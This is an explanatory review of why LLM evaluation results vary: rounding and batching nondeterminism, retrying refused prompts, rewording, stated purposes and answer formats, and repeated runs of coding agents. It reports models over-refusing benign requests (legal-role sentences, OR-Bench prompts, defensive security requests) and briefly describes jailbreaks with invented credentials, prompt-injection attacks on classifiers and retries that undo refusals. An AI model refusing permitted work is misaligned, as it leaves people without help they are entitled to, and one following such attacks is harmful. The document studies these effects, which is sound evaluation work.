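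The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1000, because rounding removes each 4, but 1000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1010. A model performs a vast number of these additions for every token. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a difference in the last digit can change which token ranks first when the top two have almost equal scores. After that, the two responses continue from different text.

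*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes the varying order of additions to batch size. Servers process requests from many users together in *batches*, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the service is, which no single user can see or control. Many engineers had assumed that the order varies because the parallel parts of a graphics processor (GPU) finish at unpredictable times. The post rejects this explanation because a server that receives exactly the same set of requests produces exactly the same responses.

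Thinking Machines sent one prompt 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters at temperature 0, and got 80 different responses. All of them began with the same 102 tokens. If the prompt had been one that the model might refuse, the model would probably have refused or started to comply long before the responses diverged.

A larger batch does not necessarily change the response more. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B alone and in batches of 8, 32 and 128. Only the response from the batch of 8 differed, starting at token 58. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, and found that accuracy varied between them even at temperature 0. The variation almost vanished when the models calculated with 32-bit numbers, which have more digits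 than the usual 16-bit ones. An evaluator who repeats someone else's test on another machine may therefore get different responses even after copying every setting.

Some commercially hosted models still vary in their answers to identical requests in late 2026. *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (2026) reports an experiment that sent each of 200 text-classification requests three times. Half contained an attack, which is text inserted to make the model choose a wrong label. At temperature 0, Kimi K3 gave the same label all three times for 100% of the clean requests and 99% of the attacked ones. Qwen 3.8 Flash did so for 98% of the clean requests and 89% of the attacked ones. GPT-6 Luna returned identical labels and probabilities every time. Labels probably change more often on attacked requests because those requests push the model towards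 two labels at once, as a borderline request pushes it towards both refusing and answering.

### How often batching changes a refusal

A model can word its responses differently and still refuse each time. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, compared responses to the same prompt at temperature 0 under different batch sizes. On three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, automated scoring labels changed in 0.51% of cases for safety prompts and 0.14% for questions that test ability. Kadadekar then read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as when a model had refused both times in different words. This lowers the estimated rate to about 0.16%, though that figure depends on one person's reading.

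When the experiment was extended to 15 models, labels changed about equally often for both kinds of prompt, so the apparent difference between them disappeared. The rate for safety prompts ranged from 0% to 2.4% across models. These counts come from automated scoring that was not checked by hand, so the true rates may well be lower. Models whose wording changed more between batch sizes also tended to have more label changes, with a correlation of 0.91. An evaluator can therefore look for the problem by comparing the responses before labelling them.

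To test whether batching was the cause, Kadadekar reran 55 cases whose labels had changed earlier. With standard software, 22 labels changed again. With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, no labels or text changed. This is strong evidence for the rounding explanation, at least on the one hardware and software setup tested. A separate test found no overall effect from which other requests share the batch, but it could have missed an effect smaller than 4.7 percentage points.

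Flips may be more common in other settings. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on harmful and benign requests, many of them disguised, for example with lookalike letters from another alphabet. When they reran the same conditions at greedy decoding, only 12% to 58% of the responses were identical, and 1.0% to 4.3% of the refusal labels flipped. A model labelled the responses, so some of these flips may be scoring errors like those Kadadekar removed by hand.

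The refusal rate on 100 harmful prompts changed by at most 2 points in the nine conditions that Zhang and colleagues repeated, because flips towards refusal nearly cancelled flips away from it. Chance would produce a change of about this size. If four labels out of 100 flip and each is equally likely to go either way, the rate typically shifts by 2 points. The difference between the refusal rates on harmful and benign prompts changed more, by 1 to 6 points over four to eight reruns, because it includes the noise in both rates.

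### Asking refused prompts again

In August 2026, Jordan sent refused prompts four more times to six larger commercial models at their default settings, which are closer to what most people use. The test covered 4,518 combinations of prompt and model, all with benign or controversial requests. Two judge models from other companies labelled each reply, and Jordan kept the 3,941 combinations for which the judges agreed on at least three of the four replies.

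| Model | Refused prompts kept | Mixture of refusals and answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 462 | 9 (1.9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 833 | 75 (9.0%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 297 | 30 (10.1%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,311 | 144 (11.0%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 336 | 37 (11.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 702 | 105 (15.0%) |

If a model refuses a prompt half the time, four repeats have an 88% chance of giving a mixture of refusals and answers. Even at a refusal probability of 90%, the chance is 34%. Only about one prompt in ten gave a mixture, so few of the prompts in the table can have had a refusal probability near 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol may have the lowest share partly because its replies seem to vary little at its default settings. When Jordan repeated conversations elsewhere in the study, 23% of the pairs of replies from this model were identical, compared with under 1% for every other model except GPT-5 mini.

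The table probably understates how many refusals a user could undo by retrying. A prompt that the model refused at first and then answered all four times does not count as mixed. The judges also disagreed most on borderline replies, so requiring them to agree removes many of the cases most likely to flip between refusal and answer. When Jordan counted a reply as a refusal if both judges called it one and as an answer otherwise, 21.8% to 34.5% of the prompts were mixed, depending on the model.

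Jordan did not resend the prompts that the models had answered the first time, so the experiment doesn't show how many of them the models would have refused on another attempt.

### Regression to the mean

Resending only refused prompts creates a statistical trap. In the earlier example of 200 prompts, the model refuses about 40 in a single run but only about 27 of those 40 on a second attempt, although nothing about it has changed. Some of the 40 were in the group only because the model happened to refuse them once. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. For prompts selected by a single refusal, the expected refusal rate on a new attempt is

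(average of p²) / (average of p)

where p is each prompt's refusal probability and the averages cover the whole set. In the example this is 0.133/0.2, or 67%, while the same prompts had a refusal rate of 100% in the run that selected them.

A developer could easily mistake this fall for progress. Suppose the developer collects the 40 refused prompts, edits the system prompt to reduce over-refusal, and tests the new version on those 40. A third of the refusals will disappear even if the edit does nothing. The developer can avoid this mistake by also rerunning the 40 prompts on the old version and comparing the two new results.

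Retrying refusals within a run has a similar effect. If the evaluator resends each refused prompt once and records a refusal only when the model refuses again, the measured refusal rate in the example drops from 20% to 13%. Shao and colleagues avoided this by not retrying in their main experiment.

The selected prompts can also seem more likely to be answered than they are. For a later experiment, Jordan chose prompts that had drawn both refusals and answers. The models had answered these prompts 42.3% of the time when Jordan selected them, but answered only 23.1% of the time in new conversations. Regression to the mean explains at least part of the drop. A prompt that a model answers 10% of the time has a 34% chance of being answered at least once in four attempts. Among such prompts, those answered at least once, and therefore selected, have an average answer rate of 29% in those four attempts.

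Benchmarks built from refusals may have the same problem. The hard subset of OR-Bench contains prompts that at least three of a group of large models rejected. If each rejection was based on a single response, the models in that group would probably refuse fewer of the prompts in a new run. Models outside the group would not get this apparent improvement, so comparing them with models in the group could be unfair.

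### Different training runs of the same recipe

Repeating a prompt measures how much one finished model's responses vary. Training also involves chance, for example in the order of the training examples. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, studied this in *fine-tuning*, the further training that adapts a finished model to a new use. They fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on each of two sets of harmless questions and answers. They ran each combination five times with different random seeds and saved a copy of the model, or checkpoint, after each of five passes through the data. They also trained Llama models on Llama's own answers to the same questions, which brought the total to 150 checkpoints.

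Fraser and colleagues tested the checkpoints on the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench and measured the share each fulfilled. Training on the human-written answers made both models fulfil more unsafe requests, even though the training data were harmless. The size of the increase depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, Llama models trained with the same data and settings fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests after four passes, a difference of about 40 requests.

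The team ran that test at a temperature of 0.7, so some of the difference comes from random token sampling. But with 440 requests, this sampling gives a single run a standard error of at most 2 points, so most of the 9-point range probably comes from training. Scores also varied when the team ran the benchmark five times on one unchanged checkpoint, generally more for fine-tuned models than for the originals.

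On average, the fine-tuned Llama models fulfilled more unsafe requests at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges for the five seeds overlapped considerably, so a researcher who had trained a model with only one seed might have found the opposite.

These are small models, and Fraser and colleagues loaded them in a compressed form, so the size of the effect may differ for the models that large developers train. With any model, more prompts and more repeats measure one checkpoint better, but only further training runs can show whether a safer result came from the training method or from a lucky seed.

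## Experiments that reword a request and count refusals

Repeated samples show how a model responds to one phrasing of a request. To test whether it responds the same way to other phrasings, researchers write several versions, keep the model and settings constant, and compare the refusal rates for each version. If the versions mean the same thing, any difference larger than chance comes from the wording.

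### Keeping the request the same

Most researchers use a language model to write the reworded versions and then filter them automatically. A common filter converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and discards versions whose embedding is too far from the original's. Such filters can't guarantee that a version still asks for the same thing.

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) shows how misclassified replies can make models look far more sensitive to wording than they are. The study measured how often models abandon an answer when the user disputes it, using five paraphrases of each kind of objection. Models were counted as abandoning their answers 0.9% of the time with one paraphrase and 25% to 30% of the time with three others. Those three had dropped an explicit request to reconsider or double-check,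 so the models responded to the objection itself instead of returning to the question. For example, when told that their friends disagreed, they replied that they had no friends. When the researchers regraded the replies counted as abandoned answers, they found that 50% to 99%, depending on the model, were of this kind.

Researchers can also deliberately change the content of a request, one feature at a time. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (2026) did this with requests that a model ought to refuse, and tested the original and edited versions on the same eight models. Changing the type of request raised the refusal rate from 52% to 88%. Openly stating the facts to be concealed raised it from 49% to 65%, and stating the requester's motive raised it from 55% to 63%. Changing the stated goal from misleading others to improving the document made no clear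 difference (44% to 41%), though only 13 rewrites tested this. The models still recognised at least 94% of the edited requests as misconduct, so the refusal rates didn't rise simply because the models had missed the misconduct in the originals. A paraphrase that accidentally changes the type of request could therefore move a refusal rate by tens of percentage points.

### Separating wording from chance

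Suppose a researcher sends five wordings of a request once each, and the model refuses two of them. It may always refuse those two wordings and never the other three, or it may refuse every wording 40% of the time. Both explanations fit the data equally well, and the researcher can distinguish them only by sending each wording repeatedly.

With K samples of each wording, where s is the share of them that the model refuses, the researcher can subtract the variation expected from chance:

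wording variance = variance of s across wordings − average of s(1 − s)/(K − 1)

The last term estimates how much s would vary if the researcher sampled the same wording again. It is undefined when K is 1.

A design that needs fewer samples repeats only the original prompt many times and each rewording a few times. If the model refuses one time in three whatever the wording, the refusal share in four samples of a rewording will typically differ from the share in twenty samples of the original by about 26 percentage points. The average size of such differences, ignoring their direction, will therefore be well above zero even though wording has no effect. The researcher can correct for this by calculating the same average for the original prompt alone, for instance by treating four of its twenty responses as if they came from a rewording and comparing them with the other sixteen. Only a change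 larger than this *repeated baseline* is evidence that wording matters.

In a five-day project in 2026, participants in an AI safety training course tested 14 models for dishonesty, attempts to persuade, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They sent each original prompt 20 times as a baseline and each of its 26 variations four times. The variations ranged from typos and formatting to changes of tone and hypothetical framing.

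Most prompt variations had no consistent effect across models and tests. Larger changes did not reliably have larger effects, and more capable models were not reliably more consistent. On the sycophancy test, nearly all the models changed more under rewording than under repetition, but this pattern was weaker on the other two tests. Hypothetical framing did consistently increase sycophancy, especially in less capable models, although a few Llama models account for much of that trend.

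The design was very unlikely to produce a clear answer because it used only seven original prompts, two or three per test. If a change of tone makes a model more sycophantic on one topic and less so on another, an average over three topics will depend mostly on which three the researchers picked. Many scores also started close to 0 or 1, which left little room to move in one direction. The project did not measure refusals, but its control would work for them unchanged.

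Most of the refusal experiments below didn't repeat the original prompts to measure how often the model switches between refusing and complying by chance. These random switches mostly cancel out over hundreds of prompts, so they can't explain large differences in refusal rates. They matter more when a researcher compares the model's responses to two particular paraphrases.

### Equal refusal rates in ParaGuard

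Anonto and colleagues built ParaGuard, a collection of about 10,000 benign prompts, to look for contradictory refusals. They took 2,000 prompts from three existing collections, including OR-Bench, and generated five variants of each. Some variants swap words or change the formality, and others soften or harden a risky keyword. Each variant had to have an embedding similarity of at least 0.60 to its original (the maximum is 1), differ enough from it in characters, and get a middling risk score from automatic safety classifiers. The similarity threshold is loose, so two requests for different things can pass it if they are on the same topic.

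For each refused prompt, the team finds the five accepted prompts that are closest in meaning. It then scores each pair of refused and accepted prompts:

pair score = 0.4 × token drift + 0.1 × probability shift + 0.5 × perplexity contrast

Token drift is the distance between the model's internal representations of the two prompts' words. Probability shift is the difference in the probabilities the model assigns to those words. Perplexity contrast is the difference between the two prompts' perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts a text as a whole. A refused prompt's *confusion index* is the average over its five pairs, and the *confusion rate* is the share of refused prompts with an index of at least 0.75.

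Two of the nine models refused almost exactly the same number of prompts but had very different confusion rates.

| Model | Prompts refused | Refusal rate | Average confusion index | Confusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 499 | 4.65% | 0.737 | 40.88% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 500 | 4.66% | 0.670 | 0.40% |

Anonto and colleagues conclude that equal refusal rates can hide very different behaviour. This is possible because ParaGuard has about 5.4 prompts per cluster, so 499 refusals could fill 93 whole clusters or be spread over 499 clusters with one refusal each. In the first case the model would treat every prompt in a cluster the same way, and in the second it would answer all the other prompts in each cluster where it refused one.

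But the confusion rate doesn't show which case applies, because it doesn't count flips. The five nearest accepted prompts can come from other clusters, so a refused prompt gets a score even if the model refused all of its paraphrases. A high score also means the model represents the refused and accepted prompts differently, which might be a reason to treat them differently rather than a sign of confusion.

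The hundredfold gap also depends heavily on the cut-off, which the team chose by trying several settings. About 204 of Mistral's refused prompts reached the 0.75 cut-off, against two of Qwen's. Yet the average indices differ by only 0.067, and the cut-off lies just above Mistral's average and far above Qwen's. If the indices roughly follow a bell curve with the reported spreads, a cut-off of 0.70 would give confusion rates of about 83% for Mistral and 19% for Qwen. Qwen's rate would still be lower, but only by a factor of about four.

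Mistral refused 9.8% of risky-looking paraphrases and 4.2% of safe ones that stayed close to the original. Among the refused prompts, the confusion rate was 28% for the risky-looking paraphrases and 59% for the safe ones. The team suggests that refusals near risky wording are more coherent, but the evidence is weak because the comparison rests on only about 18 and 32 refusals.

The refusal rates apply to an unusual setting. Anonto and colleagues placed every prompt inside the same safety instruction to imitate a moderated service, and a different instruction might have raised or lowered all the rates together. They counted any response containing words such as "sorry" or "cannot" as a refusal, so helpful answers could be counted as refusals. Most of the models are also old by late 2026, including two Llama 2 models, which refused about 60% of the prompts.

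### Asking for a doctor in nine ways

A direct comparison of refusal rates between wordings is easier to interpret. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, asked models to recommend doctors, hospitals, nursing homes and financial advisory firms in the 100 largest US metropolitan areas. They used nine wordings and sent each three times to OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which had no web search.

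The model never refused when asked to list a few well-regarded options by name. For doctors and nursing homes, it refused 64% to 84% of the time under two other wordings, which asked which provider it would pick for a family member and which it would trust most. Each combination of wording and service had 300 responses. Even if the three repeats for each city always agreed, the standard error would be at most 5 points, which is too small for chance to explain the gap.

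Across all nine wordings, the model refused an average of 31% of the requests for doctors and 40% of those for nursing homes. An evaluator who had used only one wording could have reported a refusal rate anywhere from 0% to more than twice the average.

It is debatable whether the nine wordings ask for the same thing. A user probably wants the same names from all of them, but a model can list well-regarded doctors based on reputation, whereas saying whom it would trust requires a personal judgement that it may have no basis for. Refusals also depended on wording in an earlier trial of doctor prompts. Adding an instruction to name individual doctors and not practices increased refusals from 22 to between 61 and 68 of 108 responses. Asking for a numbered list with each doctor's full name and practice did not have this effect, so Ibrahim and Zaki used that version in the main study.

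The wording with no refusals produced mostly invented doctors, so a refusal would have served the user better. Only 4% of the doctors gpt-oss-120b named matched a clinician in the right city, and even those matches appear to be coincidences between common names.

The effect also depends on the model. GPT-5.6 Terra, a commercial OpenAI model, rarely refused any of the five wordings that Ibrahim and Zaki sent it, including the one about a family member.

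### Model, task, persona and wording

In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) varied the model, task, persona and wording, so the effect of wording can be compared with the effects of the other three. They tested 16 open models on three tasks, with 15 personas and nine wordings. The tasks were to judge whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is, and how offensive it is. The prompts asked how a particular kind of person, such as a Black person or an atheist, would label the text. The nine wordings combined three phrasings with three answer formats, which ranged from an open question to an instruction to pick one of the given labels.

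Because testing every combination on every text would have been expensive, the team selected up to 1,000 texts per label and tested each with ten random combinations of persona and wording. They ran all models at temperature 0 and counted a response as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot".

The team compared the factors by calculating how far the refusal rate shifts, on average, when one factor is fixed. The choice of model mattered most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. On the offensiveness task, refusal rates ranged from 0% for Qwen2.5-32B to 87% for Llama2-13B. The average rates across models were 1.4% for sentence logic, 5.6% for politeness and 14.7% for offensiveness. Refusal rates by persona ranged from about 4% for an able-bodied person to about 15% for a Black person.

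This ranking depends on which models the researchers included. Llama 2's very high refusal rates make the choice of model look more important, while many of the other models refused almost nothing under any wording. Within a single model, refusals could depend almost entirely on the answer format. Qwen1.5-32B refused 52% of the offensiveness prompts with an open answer format, but only 17% across all three formats. If the formats were equally common, as the team intended, practically all of its refusals came from the open one. The same calculation gives the same result for Gemma2-9B.

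Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that models tend to refuse more when the prompt does not force an answer. But the two Llama 2 models refused 61% and 74% of the open prompts, below their overall averages of 77% and 87%, so they must have refused prompts in the more restrictive formats more often.

Factors can also interact, which a ranking doesn't capture. Without a persona, Qwen1.5-32B refused none of the offensiveness prompts, so it refused them only when the prompt had both a persona and an open answer format. Some of these refusals may be reasonable, since a model that declines to guess what a Black person would find offensive may be avoiding a stereotype.

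The models in this study are all fairly small and old, but newer models also vary widely in how often they refuse. *PowerBench* (2026) tested 24 models on requests that would shift power and on a control set, and their average refusal rates ranged from 1.3% to 35.2%. Wording, like random flips, therefore matters most when two models have similar refusal rates, or when an evaluator wants to know how one model will behave in a particular product.

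### Saying what the request is for

People often explain who they are or why they want something, and prompt-writing guides recommend doing so. In several experiments, such explanations increased refusals.

In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 benign prompts from OR-Bench to four small models, with and without a sentence about the user's role. When that sentence said the user was legal counsel at a national supreme court, the refusal rate roughly doubled in three of the models, with no clear effect on Qwen3 8B. A paired test on the prompts whose label changed indicates that random flips are unlikely to explain the three increases.

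The size of the effect varied with language and text. With French versions of the prompts, the supreme-court sentence raised refusals by Apertus 8B, a Swiss model, from 1.4% to 25.1%. In German, they rose only from 1.9% to 3.5%. On paragraphs from real Swiss court judgments, in English, refusals by Llama 3.1 8B rose from 18.8% to 69.0%, while Gemma 4 E4B refused almost nothing with or without the sentence.

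Kucherenko and colleagues also tested reworded role sentences on the 200 prompts about sexual topics. Llama refused 15 prompts with one version of the supreme-court sentence and 16 with the other. Apertus refused 29 with the original and 55 with the paraphrase. Both paraphrases kept refusals far above the level without a role, so the effect does not depend on one exact sentence, although rewording can nearly double the number of refusals. The team did not test an equally long sentence with no legal claim, such as a gardener's introduction, so part of the effect could come from adding any introduction at all.

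Telling a model that a request is for research has produced less consistent results. *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* describes a test in which four models were asked to turn harmful questions into safe ones of similar length and technical level. The test used the same 100 items in three runs. Adding the phrase "for AI safety research" increased refusals by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not refuse, but its responses were incomplete or poor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the task. The task is harmless, but each prompt contained a harmful question, which may have made the models more cautious.

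*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, November 2026) found an effect in the opposite direction. Cassel and colleagues asked models to write software that would give another AI model impossible tasks and collect the most severe signs of distress. One version of the request gave curiosity as the only purpose, another added that the work might inform future research, and a third said that it was not for research. Each version had four paraphrases. They counted both outright refusals and responses that removed the harmful core of the request.

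The table shows the results of both experiments in which a single sentence changed and the refusal rates are known for each model.

| Added statement | Model | Refused without it | Refused with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counsel at a supreme court | Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3% | 13.2% |
| Counsel at a supreme court | Gemma 4 E4B | 10.7% | 21.8% |
| Counsel at a supreme court | Apertus 8B | 5.6% | 12.2% |
| Counsel at a supreme court | Qwen3 8B | 2.2% | 2.6% |
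| Might inform research | Claude Opus 4.8 | 17% | 15% |
| Might inform research | Kimi K3 | 13% | 18% |
| Not for research | Claude Opus 4.8 | 17% | 51% |
| Not for research | Kimi K3 | 13% | 55% |
| Not for research | GPT-5.5 | 1% | 7% |
| Not for research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% | 4% |
| Not for research | Grok 4.3 | 1% | 10% |

The two findings about research are compatible, since they come from different models and tasks, and nobody sent both statements to the same model with the same request. Saying that the work might inform research made little difference in the November experiment. Cassel and colleagues think that Claude already treated a request with no stated purpose as research, so only denying that purpose added information. The distress request is also not plainly benign, and curiosity could reasonably be too weak a reason for a model to comply.

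Authority claims may increase refusals because they resemble *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, which often include invented credentials. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) suggests this for cybersecurity. Among defensive requests with security-sensitive keywords, models refused 50.0% of those that claimed authorisation and 28.7% of those that did not. However, the two groups contained different requests, and people may mention authorisation mainly when a request looks dangerous. Kucherenko and colleagues also tested an explicit jailbreak, which told the model that its usual restrictions did not apply. Gemma and Apertus refused more often after the supreme-court sentence than after the jailbreak. This counts against the explanation, unless the jailbreak led the models to answer some prompts they would otherwise have refused.

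These results show that an evaluator can't assume a sentence about purpose has no effect. Without the denial of research, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 16 points more often than GPT-5.5, and with it the gap was 44 points. The results don't support a general rule that giving a good reason makes refusal more likely.

A stated purpose can also change a response without changing the refusal rate, so an evaluation that records only refusals would miss the effect. In another task, Cassel and colleagues asked for software to test a model's emotional stability. Claude never refused, whatever reason the user gave. But when the user mentioned AI welfare, Claude added protections for the tested model, such as a way to stop, in 98% of cases, compared with 51% when the user gave no reason.

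### Asking for a letter

The format a model must answer in can affect whether it refuses, even when the question stays the same. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Evaluators use it to estimate how much a model knows that could help someone cause harm. Developers may want a model to refuse these questions, so the format effect here concerns missed refusals rather than over-refusals.

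In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) asked two models the same questions with and without answer options. They sampled ten responses to each open-ended question from Llama 3.1 8B and eight from Qwen3 8B, at a temperature of 0.7. Llama refused in 10% of these responses and Qwen in 1.3%. When the models had to choose a letter, refusals almost disappeared, even on questions that Llama had refused in most of its open-ended responses. Llama chose the correct letter about as often on those questions as on ones it never refused, so it could evidently identify many of the answers it had refused to write out.

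Llama refused less often in multiple-choice form mainly because of the instruction to reply with only a letter, rather than the list of options. The team took 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open form but answered correctly in multiple-choice form. With the options present but no instruction about the answer, the model gave a probability of about 0.5 to "I", the word that begins nearly all its refusals. Adding the instruction reduced this to about 0.05. The reduction was similar with three phrasings of the instruction, and placing it in the system prompt or the user's message made no difference.

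To find the cause inside the model, the researchers identified the attention heads, components that pass information between words, that contributed most to the choice of letter. Switching off ten of them in Llama lowered the probability of the correct letter from about 0.77 to 0.65 and raised that of "I" from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off ten randomly chosen heads had little effect. This suggests that choosing a letter competes with refusing, although most of the suppressed refusals did not return, and in Qwen almost none did.

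The team measured the two refusal rates somewhat differently. For open-ended questions, it searched the full response for refusal phrases. For multiple-choice questions, it looked only at the most likely first token and counted anything other than A, B, C or D as a refusal. The team also rephrased 830 questions, 23% of the total, so that they made sense without options. These differences probably don't explain the main result, because the test of the letter instruction kept the questions, options and measurement the same.

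A high score on WMDP in its usual format therefore shows that a model has dangerous knowledge, but is weak evidence of whether it would share that knowledge if simply asked. The effect may not extend to every model or choice format. GPT-6 Luna Decisions, which also must choose from a list, often refused when the choices were random, so restricting the possible answers may increase refusals when none of them fits.

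## Experiments that repeat or reword benign tasks

On tasks that models rarely refuse, runs are labeled pass or fail. Each task has a probability of success, and a single run samples it only once. Some users need to know something other than the average success rate. For example, a programmer whose tests catch every bad fix can let a model try five times and keep the fix that works, but a customer who acts on the first answer needs a model that is right every time.

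### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

*pass@1* is the chance that one attempt succeeds, *pass@k* the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* the chance that all k succeed. If an evaluator attempts a task m times and c attempts succeed, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, or zero if b is larger than a. The formulas go through every possible set of k attempts among the m. pass@k is the share of sets with at least one success, and pass^k is the share with nothing but successes. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

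Suppose a model attempts three tasks five times each and succeeds five times on the first, twice on the second and never on the third. For the second task, seven of the ten possible pairs of attempts contain at least one success and one pair contains two, so pass@2 is 0.7 and pass^2 is 0.1. Averaged over the three tasks, pass@1 is 47%, pass@2 is 57% and pass^2 is 37%.

Putting the observed success rate, 2/5, straight into the probability formulas makes pass@k too low and pass^k too high on average. Here it gives 0.64 for pass@2 and 0.16 for pass^2. Unbiased estimates also need at least k attempts per task, so a single run can only estimate pass@1.

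Over repeated runs, pass@k and pass^k can distinguish a consistent model from an erratic one with the same pass@1. A model that always solves the same half of the tasks and never the other half has a pass@5 and a pass^5 of 50%, while a model with a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt has a pass@5 of 97% and a pass^5 of 3%.

### Ten runs of the same coding agents

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the largest experiment of this kind. The experiment tested *agents*, models that work in many steps and use tools, for example to search files or run commands. The software that connects the model to its tools is called a scaffold. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Automated tests check whether the agent's change resolves the issue.

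The team ran each of three open models in two scaffolds, nano-agent and R2E-Gym, at the recommended temperature and at zero. DeepSWE-preview is Qwen3-32B with further training for coding, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model from the French company Mistral. Ten runs of each of the twelve configurations produced 60,000 *trajectories*, the full records of what the agents wrote and what the tools returned. The table shows the average score, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets, in percentage points.

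| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

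The best and worst of the ten runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart, depending on the configuration. Many papers report improvements of 2 or 3 points based on one run per agent. If two equally good agents both have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, their single-run scores will differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time, and by at least 3 points about 16% of the time.

Individual tasks varied much more than the totals. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%. It solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5), so 37.4% of tasks flipped between success and failure. More than half of its pass@1 score therefore came from tasks it solved only some of the time. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, pass@5 was 76.2% and pass^5 was 49.1%, so 27.1% of tasks flipped.

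These figures can't be worked out from the average score alone. If DeepSWE-preview had the same 34.4% chance of solving every task, it would have solved 88% of the tasks at least once in five attempts and 0.5% of them every time. The real figures are much closer together because the agent nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others.

### How small differences grow

An agent's tool results also become input for its next step, so a small early difference can change the rest of the attempt. Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs token by token and found that they usually diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent at temperature 1, the median first difference was at the fifth token.

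In one example, Qwen3-32B had to change how Django, a toolkit for building websites, handles lists that are split into pages. Two runs at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens. In one, the model then wrote that it would search for the relevant class. It looked in a single file and later put its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the other, it wrote that it would check the source code, searched a whole directory and solved the task.

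The example is plausible, but the point where two texts first differ may not be the point that decides the outcome. Any two sampled texts will differ early, and most differences in phrasing probably don't matter. To find the decisive step, Bjarnason and colleagues would have had to restart an agent many times from successive points in one trajectory and see where its success rate changed, which they did not do.

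Differences between runs can grow larger on longer tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 106 office tasks that mostly involve several business applications and more than 100 steps. It scored each attempt by the weighted share of checkpoints passed, and reset the software to the same state before every run. In three attempts at one task, handling a staff grievance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0, 0.214 and 0.679.

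On an expense claim task, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10 in three runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70. An evaluator who ran the task only once could have ranked either model far ahead, since Qwen led by 0.70 in the first run and trailed by 0.60 in the third. ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 all three times, which Shi and colleagues take as a sign of a consistent failure. Three runs are weak evidence for that, because a model that does badly half the time has a 12.5% chance of doing badly three times in a row.

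Shi and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common such swings are. Across the four models the team ran repeatedly, keeping the best of three partial scores for each task raised the average by about 8 points.

### Temperature zero is no remedy

Greedy decoding did not make the coding agents' scores more stable. The standard deviation between runs was the same as at the recommended temperature in two of the table's six rows and higher in the other four. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the increases may be due to chance. Rounding differences on the servers still make the runs diverge, only somewhat later. In nano-agent, DeepSWE-preview's runs first differed at a median of token 56 instead of token 5, still very early in a long trajectory.

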